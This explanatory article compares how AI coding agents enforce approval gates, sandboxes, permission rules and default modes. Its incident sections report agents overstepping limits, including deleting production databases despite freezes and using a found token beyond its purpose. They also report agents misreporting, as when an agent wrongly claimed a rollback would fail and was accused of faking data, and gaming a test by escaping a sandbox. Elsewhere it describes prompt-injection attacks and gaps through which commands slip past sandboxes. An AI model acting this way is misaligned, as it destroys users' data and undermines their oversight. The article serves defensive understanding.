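# How AI coding agents enforce command approval, sandboxing and other user-set safety controls

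## How a coding agent acts on a computer and where controls can stop it

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work on a computer. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands and reacts to the results. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, all of which can run on the developer's own machine. Running there makes them useful, but it is also why people want to limit them. A user can choose which commands the agent may run without asking, which folders it may change, whether the programs it runs may use the network, and what records of its activity leave the machine.

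These settings often appear together in one configuration file and look alike, but some are enforced much more strongly than others. Some are only instructions that the model reads, some are checks in the agent's own software, and some are restrictions that the operating system places on every program the agent starts.

### The model and the harness

A language model produces only text, so other software has to open files and start programs for it. Developers call this software the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. This includes the loop that keeps the work going, the tools, the safety controls and the code that selects what text the model receives.

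Mini-SWE-Agent, the simplest harness in that comparison, has about 100 lines of code. Its loop sends the conversation to the model, runs the command the model wrote as a new process, adds the output to the conversation and repeats. Its safety controls are caps on cost, steps and running time. The loop does not check whether a command should be run, so a developer has to add any such check.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs a larger version of the same loop. The harness sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The entry for the shell tool, which runs commands, has fields for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. The model replies with either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its fields. The harness carries out the call, appends the result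 to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

Unless something restricts it, the harness does all this with the user's authority. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that an installed agent inherits the user's access to files, credentials and the network. The paper contrasts this with Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that a program should start with no access and receive only what its job needs. A coding agent usually starts with the user's access, and its controls then restrict it.

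### The path of one command

Suppose a developer with a JavaScript project types "run the tests". The request passes through six stages.

1. **The harness builds the prompt.** It combines the request with standing instructions from the vendor and with any instruction files from the user or the project. Codex also inserts a description of its file and network limits and of when to ask for permission. A control can act here as text. It can also act by omission: if a Claude Code user denies a whole tool, the harness drops that tool from the model's list.
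2. **The model replies with a tool call.** Here it names the shell tool and the command `npm test`. Nothing has happened on the machine yet. The model's training and instructions may lead it to propose something else, or to decline.
3. **The approval gate handles the call.** This is the part of the harness that runs a call, refuses it or holds it for approval. According to Anthropic's guide to its Agent SDK, Claude Code first runs any hooks, which are scripts the user has attached to such events, and it applies the user's deny and ask rules even if a hook approves the call.
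4. **The harness starts a shell,** the program that interprets typed commands, and hands it the line. If the user has turned on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network addresses a process can reach, the shell starts inside it.
5. **The shell starts subprocesses.** It launches npm, which looks up the project's test script and launches that. The script may start a test runner, several workers, a browser and a local database. None of these launches is a tool call, so the approval gate never receives them. Only the operating system can still stop what they do.
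6. **The output goes back to the model.** The harness adds what the programs printed to the conversation. A control can inspect that text first, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such inspection in Claude Code.

Anthropic's permissions documentation uses this command as its example of stage 3. In Manual mode, the user sees the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test`, and up to four choices: approve once, stop asking about commands that start with `npm test`, switch to a mode in which a classifier reviews actions, or refuse.

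The user does not see the test script. The two-word command on the screen runs whatever the project's `package.json` file lists under "test", and the agent may have edited that file a few minutes earlier. A user who picks "don't ask again" saves a rule that also covers later sessions in the same repository, even if the script has changed by then. The user approves the text of the command at stage 3, before its effects occur at stage 5.

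### Three kinds of control

A **prompt-only rule** is a limit that exists only in text the model reads. For example, "Never touch the production database" in a project's instruction file is a prompt-only rule if no other setting enforces it. The model decides each time whether to comply, and it can apply the rule only to actions it recognises as covered. Such a rule can express limits that no file pattern could capture, but nothing forces the model to follow it. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions shape what Claude attempts but do not change "what Claude Code allows". *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents. In its classification of enforcement, a prompt-only rule falls under "None" because it relies on the agent's best effort to comply.

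The same sentence can also accompany a limit that software enforces. Codex describes its sandbox to the model, but the sandbox would block the same writes even if the model ignored the description. The description mostly helps the model avoid actions that will fail.

A **harness-enforced control** is a check that the harness makes before it carries out a tool call. The harness may use ordinary code to compare the call with a list of rules. It may also ask the user, or a model reviewer (a language model that answers in the user's place), and then act on the reply. Michael and Roesner count rule-checking code and the user's own answers as deterministic enforcement, but not an AI model's verdict, which can vary and which an attacker may be able to influence. A harness can therefore strictly enforce an unreliable decision.

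These checks cover only what is explicit in a tool call. For example, a Claude Code rule can deny reading `.env`, a file where projects often keep passwords. According to Anthropic, the rule blocks the agent's file-reading tool and recognised shell commands, such as `cat`, that name the file, but it does not block a Python or Node script that opens the file itself. A test suite run this way can load `.env` for good reasons and print part of it in an error message, giving the model text that the rule was meant to withhold.

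An **OS-enforced control** is a limit that the operating system applies to a process whatever the model or harness decides. Every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. The kernel allows or refuses the request according to limits that the harness or an administrator set before the process started. The mechanisms differ between macOS, Linux and Windows. Subprocesses inherit the limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists git, package managers and test runners as programs that stay inside the same boundary when Codex starts them. In the test environments of *Permission Denied* (2026), which enforce every restriction this way, a coding agent that hits a limit gets only an ordinary system error, such as a notice that the disk is read-only.

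The kernel's permission checks don't depend on an action's purpose. If the agent can write to its workspace, the folder it is meant to work in, the kernel allows it both to save a test report and to delete the source code. A rule that exists only in the prompt can at least distinguish between the two, and an approval gate might catch the deletion.

Limits enforced by the operating system also don't cover what the agent does outside a sandboxed process. According to a University of Vermont guide updated in August 2026, Claude Code's sandbox restricts shell commands and all their child processes, but permission rules govern the built-in Read tool. A user needs both the sandbox and permission rules to keep a file from the agent altogether. Bolin writes that the sandbox in Codex applies to Codex's own shell tool but not to tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer an agent extra tools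 through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Those servers have to supply their own safeguards.

The sandbox also depends on the harness, which starts it and can therefore run a command without it. According to Anthropic, a privileged process outside Claude Code's sandbox decides whether to apply it to each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can let a command run outside the sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues found no built-in OS sandbox in the July 2026 releases of Hermes, Mistral Vibe or Pi, which leaves their users with harness checks or isolation they set up themselves.

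### Where the harm comes from

In its article on containment, Anthropic sorts the risks by origin. The first is **user misuse**, through malice or carelessness. A user may tell the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command that the user doesn't understand. The second is **model misbehaviour**, where the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. The third is **external attackers**, who reach the agent through tools, files or the network, using either conventional exploits against the harness or prompt injection.

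Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. It works because the model receives the user's request, README files, bug reports and test output as one stream of text, and no mechanism reliably marks which parts are instructions and which are data. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the developer's machine, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. In July, Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could steer coding agents into retrieving sensitive data with the developer's permissions. Training helps a good deal. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic puts the success rate against its Claude Opus 4.7 model at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt, but at 5–6% when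 an attacker can adapt and try 100 times. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its later Mythos 5 model had the best result up to that point on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Even with a low success rate per attempt, an agent that reads outside text all day remains at risk.

The three origins can also overlap. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked for help running it. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude Code sent them in 24 of 25 runs. An attacker wrote the instructions and a trusted user pasted them in, so a defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment, which apply regardless of who originated the action, work in such a case. These limits are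 file boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach and egress controls, which restrict where data can go over the network.

### What the agent can do, and when it must ask

Developers of every coding agent must decide what it can do and when it must ask for permission. Codex has a separate setting for each. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* defines the sandbox mode as what Codex can technically do when it runs commands, including where it can write and whether it can reach the network. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask before it acts.

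The main sandbox modes are `read-only`, `workspace-write`, which permits changes inside the workspace, and `danger-full-access`, which removes the limits. Under the approval policy `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a small set it treats as safe. Under `on-request`, it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under `never`, it does not ask. Users can combine any sandbox mode with any approval policy, and each combination leads to a different result for the request to run the tests. The table assumes that the user has not enabled network access for the sandbox.

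| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | What happens to "run the tests" |
|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | `on-request` | Codex asks before running the command. |
| `workspace-write` | `untrusted` | Codex asks, because a test command can run arbitrary code. |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | The tests run without a question. Codex asks if they need the network. |
| `workspace-write` | `never` | The tests run without a question. Any that need the network fail. |
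| `danger-full-access` | `never` | The tests run without a question and with the user's full access. |

The last two rows show that how often an agent asks for approval is not a reliable measure of its freedom. Codex is equally silent in both. In one, a malicious test script can damage the workspace but cannot send anything out, while in the other it can do whatever the user can.

OpenAI also treats the sandbox and approval settings separately for its own staff. *Running Codex safely* describes a configuration that requires staff to keep Codex in one of the two restricted sandbox modes, while a model reviewer takes over approval requests.

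A user's approval can also exempt a command from the sandbox's protection. Under `on-request`, the sandbox applies unless Codex asks to run a command outside it and the user agrees. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists approved escalations among the things its sandbox profiles do not govern.

In Claude Code, by contrast, permission rules both set boundaries and determine when the user must decide. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, these rules apply to tool calls, with deny rules setting boundaries and ask rules requiring a decision. The sandbox adds a second boundary beneath the rules for shell commands. When the sandbox is on, sandboxed commands run without a prompt by default, even if the user has a general rule to ask before every shell command, according to Anthropic's documentation for releases up to at least version 2.1.292. A narrower rule, such as one to ask before `git push`,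 still produces a prompt.

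## Rules that exist only in prompts and instruction files

The easiest way to limit a coding agent is to tell it what not to do, which requires no knowledge of permission settings. A user can type "don't change anything in the payments folder" into the conversation or put the same sentence in an instruction file, a text file in the project that the harness loads for the model. Claude Code uses `CLAUDE.md`, Gemini CLI uses `GEMINI.md`, and Codex and several other agents use `AGENTS.md`. In either place, the rule is prompt-only unless the user also sets up a control that enforces it.

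### How a rule reaches the model

A rule in an instruction file reaches the model only when the harness loads that file, while a rule typed in chat is part of the conversation from then on. Eight of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied find instruction files automatically. Codex combines the `AGENTS.md` files from the project's top folder down to the agent's working folder. Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe and OpenCode can also add files from subfolders on demand. Until a subfolder's instruction file is loaded, the model does not have its rules, and may run a command from another folder that changes files in that subfolder.

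Rules in instruction files also last longer than rules given in chat. When a long session exceeds the amount of text a model can take in, nine of the eleven harnesses have a model summarise the earlier conversation. A rule from the first message then survives only if the summary includes it. Anthropic lists `CLAUDE.md` among the material that Claude reloads at every start, but warns that an attacker's injected text, if it gets into such a file, also returns in every later session.

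### Why nothing stops the action

Suppose a prompt tells the model not to edit the payments folder, but the model proposes an edit there anyway. The harness receives an ordinary tool call with a path and some new text, and it makes the change if the user's settings allow edits there. The instruction could only have worked earlier, while the model was deciding what to propose. If the user has turned on a model reviewer, it may take the instruction into account, but it is also a model interpreting text.

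A model can also try to follow a rule and still break it. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a September 2026 case in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions were to change only a test copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its headline. A junction is a folder entry that leads to a different folder. The evidence is thin, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* calls the deletion alleged. If the account is right, the agent misjudged where the test copy ended. An operating-system limit allowing writes only to the test copy's files would not have depended on that judgement.

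Prompt injection can also override a rule. To counter it, Hermes and OpenHands wrap tool results in markers that label them as untrusted, and Barbaste and colleagues found that both harnesses also neutralise fake markers inside the wrapped text. The labels make an attack easier for the model to recognise, but the model can still follow the injected instructions.

### Where prompt-only rules stand among permission systems

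Michael and Roesner sort enforcement into seven classes and put prompt-only rules in the class "None". Between April and early June 2026 they collected 30 papers and proposals, starting from influential work on agent security and following citations. They dropped nine that concerned models without tools, set one policy for all users or described no concrete system. For each of the remaining 21, they recorded how users state a rule, how the system turns it into an internal policy, and how the system enforces that policy while the agent runs.

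The table applies their enforcement classes to one rule, "never touch the production database". They order the classes from least user control to most.

| Enforcement class | What checks the rule | Deterministic? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the agent, which does its best to comply | No |
| External | A check supplied by a third party, such as the maker of the database tool | Not assured |
| AI guardrail | A model that judges each action | No |
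| Generated per query | Code that a model writes anew for each task | No |
| Generated from policy | Code that a model writes once, from the rule | No |
| Non-AI automation | Ordinary code that compares each action with the rule | Yes |
| User-in-the-loop | The user, who decides when an action comes up | Yes |

Most of the proposals that define a threat model treat the agent itself as the source of danger, because it may hallucinate or follow injected text. On that view, a prompt-only rule leaves enforcement to the component most likely to fail.

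A user can write rules in ordinary language without being limited to the weakest class. Six of the 21 systems accept such rules, and two of them, FORGE and IronCurtain, also enforce their policies deterministically. A system can do this by having a model translate each rule into a formal policy before the agent starts work. The translation is then the weak point, because the code will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one.

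Across the survey, twelve systems enforce rules deterministically, twelve make them easier to state, and eleven define them with a formal method. No system fully does all three, and none has a proof that its enforcement code is correct.

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial products as an ordinary user would: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex, the only coding agent of the five. They found that these products tend either to ask the user constantly or to leave the decision to a model whose workings the user can neither see nor fully control. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

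A control in a settings screen can also be weaker than it looks. The researchers set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but a logged request showed that creating one required no approval. They attributed this to an automatic review that the interface did not disclose, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July 2026. Because the products are closed-source, the researchers could infer how enforcement works only from its results.

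### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit is an online service whose AI agent builds and runs software. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, during what NDTV describes as a 12-day coding experiment. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent deleted the data without first showing the change, although it had a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to screenshots reported by SFist (2025).

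The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, and LatestLY reproduces a post in which he wrote that the rollback "did work". He also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

When Lemkin asked why it had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reported. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it after the event, in response to a question, and had just been wrong about the rollback.

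Both the freeze and the directive existed only as written instructions. The agent was working in development, where programmers build and test changes, but it could access the production database, which held the live data. On 20 July Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that this should never have been possible. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, which Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically".

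That separation would have saved Lemkin's data even if the agent had ignored every instruction, as long as it had no production credentials. It would not have enforced the freeze, because the agent could still have changed the code and the development database. Masad also announced a "planning-only" mode in which users can work with the agent without risking live code. If the software withholds write access in that mode, it enforces the freeze.

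### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, suffered a similar loss on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and the hosting company, Railway, gives its side in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the central facts.

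PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the service used for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deletions. One request, which Crane says took nine seconds, removed the production database. The backups stored with it also disappeared from view.

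PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers had to serve people whose reservations were no longer in the system. Railway recovered the missing data from its own infrastructure, and Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's announcement of the recovery on 27 April.

Crane had written explicit safety rules into the project's configuration, and Cursor supplied its own in the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model. When asked for an explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requested them, and wrote that it had broken the rule. The deletion was a web request, not a git command, so it did not literally break that rule, and a harness rule blocking destructive git commands would not have stopped it. The written rule could at least have covered the deletion if the model had applied it by analogy before acting.

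Crane's conclusion was that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the services an agent can reach. Several enforced limits could have prevented the loss:

- **A narrower token.** Abdelwahab writes that Railway already offered tokens restricted to one project or environment, although its interface did not make the choice obvious. Crane maintains that every token had full power. A token restricted to staging would have stopped this deletion, but it might have been useless for its original purpose if the domains belonged to the live service. A token that could only manage domains would have fitted the task exactly.
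- **A delay before deletion.** Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface deleted at once. After the incident Railway extended the delay to both. The delay does not stop a mistaken deletion, but it gives people time to reverse it.
- **A file limit on the agent.** If the agent's processes could not have opened the file that held the token, the agent could not have used it.

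Crane also recounts a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in how the product enforced Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to read-only work until the user approves a plan. The bug left the typed instruction as the user's only protection.

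### What prompt rules can do that other controls cannot

Many useful limits cannot be written as a list of files or commands. Whether an edit follows the instruction "Fix the login bug, but don't change how the page behaves for existing customers" depends on what the edit does, and an edit that breaks the rule can be in the same file as one that follows it. The same goes for "don't weaken a test to make it pass". A permission rule can lock the test files, but then the agent can't repair a test that is wrong.

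Michael and Roesner see similar advantages in the proposals that accept ordinary language. Users aren't limited to a fixed menu and don't have to learn a configuration format. They can also explain the reason for a rule, which helps a model apply it to cases they did not foresee. Railway enforces limits and also publishes guidance for agents on what to check before deploying.

This case is stronger if models reliably follow what they read. Researchers can measure one part of that reliability, resistance to prompt injection. In the spring 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.7 given earlier, repetition alone could explain why attacks had a higher success rate over 100 attempts. If each attempt independently succeeded at the single-attempt rate of 0.1%, about 10% of 100-attempt series would include at least one success.

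An injection benchmark measures only one way a prompt rule can fail, so its score does not estimate how often an agent will break a user's rule during ordinary work. The agents at Replit and PocketOS broke their instructions during such work, with no attacker involved.

### The move from prompt text to configuration

Vendors also write prompt rules, and some changed their approach during 2026. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight harnesses in April and again in July, and concluded that policy on agents' behaviour was moving from the prompt, which the model reads, into configuration, which the platform enforces.

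The prompts for Codex's newest models no longer contained the rules against committing code (recording changes in the project's history) or adding unrequested extras. Feature flags, which are switches in the software, replaced these rules. Mistral Vibe deleted a "Never Commit" rule and rebuilt its prompt around seven levels of precedence among instructions. OpenHands now teaches its model how to commit.

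Only the Codex change is clearly a move into configuration. Mistral's order of precedence is still text that the model has to apply, and lessons in committing are also instructions. Even a feature flag enforces a limit only if the harness checks the flag before acting. If the flag only adds or removes a sentence in the prompt, the rule still exists only in the prompt.

Barbaste and colleagues also attribute the trend to newer models having absorbed norms that vendors used to spell out. That may explain the missing rule against unrequested extras better than enforcement in code does, because ordinary code can detect a commit but cannot easily determine whether the user wanted an extra feature. Replacing a sentence in the prompt with a check makes the limit firmer. If a vendor instead drops the sentence because the model usually behaves that way anyway, the limit still depends on the model,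 and the user can no longer find it written down.

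## What the default settings allow and who can change them

A new user has usually written no permission rules, so the vendor's defaults determine what the agent may do in its first session. These defaults differ widely between products, and some changed during 2026. The user, the project's other developers and an employer's administrators can change them later, so the harness needs an order of precedence for conflicting settings.

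### What a new user gets

The table covers local sessions with unchanged settings. "Asks" means the harness waits for the user's answer. The Claude Code row follows Anthropic's documentation, and the Codex row follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026. The other rows describe the July 2026 releases that Barbaste and colleagues studied, except for OpenCode's November entry, which comes from *ParseGap* (Li, 2026).

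| Agent and date | File reads | File writes | Shell commands | Network | OS sandbox | Headless mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.302 or later, late 2026 | Runs; asks at the first read outside the workspace | Runs in the workspace, except for protected files; a model reviewer judges the rest | Runs read-only commands; a model reviewer judges most others | Open, subject to the model reviewer | Off | Refuses calls that need approval |
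| Codex CLI, by June 2026 | Runs | Runs in the workspace; asks elsewhere | Runs inside the sandbox; asks to leave it | Off for commands | On | Keeps the sandbox; the user sets its mode with a flag |
| Gemini CLI, July 2026 | Unconfirmed | Asks | Asks | Asks before shell commands | Available | Unconfirmed |
| OpenCode, July 2026 | Runs in the project; asks for `.env` and outside paths | Runs in the project; asks outside it | Runs; asks if it recognises an outside path | Open | None | Refuses requests (July) or allows them (2.3.0, November) |
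| Pi, July 2026 | Runs | Runs | Runs | Open | None | Runs |

Codex has the firmest default limits of the five. It runs commands without asking, but the operating system confines their writes to the current folder and temporary directories such as `/tmp`. Inside the workspace, `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` stay read-only, so a sandboxed command can't alter the repository's metadata or the agent's own configuration. If the folder isn't under version control, Codex recommends read-only mode, presumably because the user would have no easy way to undo an edit.

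This default restricts writing much more than reading. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the Codex sandbox on Linux mounts the whole file system as read-only and then allows writing in the permitted folders. A command can still read a private key in the user's home directory. With the network off, the command can't send the key anywhere itself, but anything it prints goes back to the model.

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, but it now mostly starts in auto mode, which uses a model reviewer. Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option, which its *Auto mode for Claude Code* told developers to enable with a flag. Version 2.1.228 made it the starting mode on macOS and Linux for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, and version 2.1.283 extended that to every plan. Some sessions still start in Manual mode, which asks before most edits, commands and network requests. They include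 sessions in organisations with Anthropic's HIPAA configuration for health data, sessions with a model that doesn't support auto mode, and sessions for users who had already chosen Manual in their own settings.

The reviewer's default rules allow Claude to push to any ordinary branch of the current repository, including the main one, and to install the dependencies that the project declares. Claude can also read `.env` and send a credential to the service it belongs to. The reviewer blocks force pushes, production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and commands that download code and immediately run it. Users who want to approve ordinary pushes themselves have to add an ask rule.

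Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and isn't available on native Windows. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the sandbox is enabled but can't start, for example because a component is missing, commands run without it. The `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead. In a default session, then, no operating-system sandbox restricts a command that the reviewer approves by mistake.

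OpenCode allows everything inside the project, with a few exceptions. It asks for approval before it accesses a path outside the project, reads `.env` or continues when the agent appears stuck in a loop. Pi, a deliberately small open-source harness, doesn't ask for approval, and its tools run with the user's own permissions. The reason given in its documentation is that a partial sandbox inside the program "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That is a fair warning about weak sandboxes, but Pi's approach leaves isolation to users who may not know they need to provide it. Pi includes an example extension of about 80 lines that asks for approval before running commands such as `sudo`.

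Suppose an agent proposes a `cp` command that overwrites `~/.zshrc`, a file of commands that the user's shell runs whenever it starts. Codex's sandbox blocks the write, and Codex has to ask before it can run the command outside the sandbox. Claude Code sends the command to its reviewer. Gemini CLI and OpenCode ask the user, and Pi overwrites the file.

If a Python script makes the same change, Codex's sandbox still blocks the write. OpenCode receives only the command that starts Python, which its defaults allow. Claude Code's reviewer may detect the problem if the agent wrote the script earlier in the session, because it receives earlier edits. If the script was already in the project, the reviewer has less information, because Claude Code omits file contents from its requests to the reviewer.

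### What each mode turns off

Most agents group their settings into named modes, but modes with similar names allow different things in different products. The table shows the closest equivalents in three agents. Each Codex entry combines a sandbox mode with an approval policy, except the last, which is a single flag.

| Purpose | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without making changes | `plan` | `read-only` with `on-request` | Plan |
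| Ask before most actions | Manual | `read-only` with `untrusted` | Default |
| Edit freely, but ask about commands | `acceptEdits` | `workspace-write` with `untrusted` | Auto-edit |
| Ask nothing | `bypassPermissions` | `--yolo` | YOLO |

Gemini CLI's plan mode lists every tool for the model but lets it use only read-only tools. Claude Code's plan mode blocks edits until the user approves the plan but lets Claude explore with shell commands. When auto mode is available, the model reviewer evaluates those commands by default.

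This protection disappears in one common setup. Anthropic says that Claude Code no longer enforces plan mode's blocks if the user starts an interactive terminal session with bypass mode available, even without switching it on. Only the model's instruction to plan without editing remains, and Claude Code will run any edit the model attempts without asking the user. Claude Code still enforces the blocks in headless runs and in the VS Code chat panel.

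Approving a plan also changes the mode. The first option on the approval screen normally switches the session to auto mode, or to bypass mode if the session was started with bypass enabled. A user who wants to check each edit must choose the manual approval option.

Modes that accept edits let the agent change files without asking. In Gemini CLI, shell commands still need approval in this mode. Claude Code's `acceptEdits` also approves common file commands inside the workspace, including `rm`, which deletes files, and `mv`, which moves them. A user who expects to review changes afterwards may find a file deleted, and version control can restore it only if someone had committed it.

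Bypass modes turn off almost all approval requests, but products differ in which other protections they keep. Codex's `--yolo` flag removes the approval requests and the sandbox. It also switches web search from OpenAI's stored copies of pages to live results, which gives an attacker another way to get text to the model. A user who only wants to stop the approval requests can set the approval policy to `never` and keep the sandbox.

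Claude Code's bypass mode turns off most approval prompts but doesn't change the sandbox setting. Deny rules still block actions, explicit ask rules still trigger prompts, and Claude Code still asks for approval when it recognises an attempt to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder. In the terminal, it refuses the deletion if the user doesn't answer within two minutes. Version 2.1.311 added an environment variable that turns off the deletion check. Allow rules have no effect in bypass mode because there is nothing left for them to approve.

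In bypass mode, Claude Code's sandbox doesn't reliably contain a session unless the user sets `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false`. Otherwise, when a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may ask to run it again outside. The user sees that request in Manual mode, but Anthropic says the retry runs without a prompt in bypass mode.

Anthropic recommends bypass mode only in containers or virtual machines without internet access. The harness partly enforces this advice. On Linux and macOS, it will not start in bypass mode with administrator rights unless it detects that it is in a sandbox. The first interactive session also shows a warning, and the user must accept responsibility before continuing.

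Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, enforces a stricter minimum. Barbaste and colleagues found that it refuses twelve command patterns on the user's own machine even in its bypass mode, including formatting a disk and deleting the whole file system. It reads the bypass setting only once, at startup, so an injected instruction can't switch the mode on later. The command checks catch only the listed patterns, and Hermes has no operating-system sandbox to restrict commands they miss.

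### When nobody is there to answer

Developers also run agents from scripts, for example to review each new code change on a server. In this headless mode, nobody is there to answer an approval request. The harness can refuse the action, allow it or pass the decision to a model. Refusing may leave the job unfinished. If the harness allows every action that would otherwise need approval, an ask rule no longer restricts anything.

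From version 2.1.302, a Claude Code run started with `claude -p` begins in Manual mode, even though interactive sessions begin in auto mode. Any call in the run that needs approval fails unless the developer has set up a rule or another program to approve it. Before that version, some such runs could start in auto mode, including runs in which the user had turned telemetry off. A pipeline that worked before may therefore stop halfway after an update.

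Developers can still select auto mode for a headless run. In an interactive session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. A headless run with no substitute for the user can't go back to asking. The blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working and may try something else.

Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode denies every call that would normally prompt for approval, including calls that match an ask rule. It runs only the calls that Manual mode allows without asking or that the developer has approved in advance. This suits a pipeline with a short list of known commands.

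A typing error such as a missing comma could also remove a project's deny rules from an automated, headless run without stopping it. Claude Code stores its settings as JSON. If a settings file contains invalid JSON, an interactive session shows an error and offers to fix it. According to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, a headless run normally skips the broken file and continues with the other settings.

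In Codex, the sandbox can limit what the agent does when no one is present. OpenAI suggests `workspace-write` for unattended jobs that need to edit files and `read-only` with `never` for those that only need to inspect them. A command that needs more access fails. Gemini CLI's developers intended YOLO mode for scripts, but it approves every action, so any limit has to come from a sandbox or the machine running the agent.

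Reports conflict on how OpenCode handles approval requests in headless runs. Barbaste and colleagues report from the July source code that it rejects them all, while Li reports that version 2.3.0, tested in November, allows them. OpenCode may have changed its behaviour between those releases, or the studies may have looked at different parts of the product, because the July code contained a second permission engine that denied by default. Anyone who relies on an ask rule in a pipeline needs to test the installed version. A deny rule is safer because it leaves no request to answer, and OpenCode 2.3.0 enforced the deny rules in Li's control trials.

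Two other agents had permissive defaults in Li's tests. Continue CLI 1.5.47 allows shell commands in headless mode, and Cline CLI 3.0.74 has no list of permitted commands in Act mode, where it carries out work. Li tested each agent with commands whose effects a read-only policy would prohibit. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, Continue produced the prohibited effect in all five trials and Cline in all four. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Continue produced it in three of five trials and Cline in three of four. In the other three trials, the model made no shell call, so its own refusal prevented the action. Continue still enforced a rule against `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights.

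### Which setting wins

Claude Code reads settings from several places. When two of them give different values for the same setting, it uses the value from the highest level in this list:

1. managed settings from the organisation
2. settings passed on the command line for one session
3. the user's local settings for one project
4. settings that everyone in the project shares
5. the user's settings for all projects

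The built-in default applies only if no other source sets a value. Personal settings for all projects have the next-lowest priority, which may surprise users. If a developer's personal file selects `plan` as the starting mode and the project's shared file selects `acceptEdits`, terminal sessions in that project start in `acceptEdits`. The developer can override this by putting `plan` in the project's local file.

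Claude Code treats auto mode as an exception and doesn't let a project's files select it. According to Anthropic, if those files specify auto mode anyway, the harness uses the built-in default and ignores the mode in the user's own file. That default has been auto mode since version 2.1.283. A developer whose own file selects Manual can therefore still start in auto mode when opening a project whose shared file selects auto. A command-line flag would avoid this for one session.

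Permission rules follow the five levels differently. Claude Code combines the rules from all files, so a rule in one file doesn't erase a rule in another. It then checks deny rules, ask rules and allow rules, in that order. Anthropic states that the first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific.

A developer who often updates a documentation branch might have a user rule that allows exactly `git push origin docs`, while the company's managed settings deny `git push *`, which covers every command that starts with those words. When the agent proposes the push to the documentation branch, Claude Code merges the rules from both files, checks the deny rules and finds a match, so it refuses the command without considering the developer's allow rule.

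The company's rule takes precedence here because it is a deny rule. The command would also be blocked if the developer had written the deny rule and the company had written the exception. The table shows the results of other combinations, assuming no other rule matches the command.

| User's rule | Managed rule | Result for `git push origin docs` |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Deny | Claude Code refuses. |
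| Allow | Ask | Claude Code asks. |
| Deny | Allow | Claude Code refuses. |
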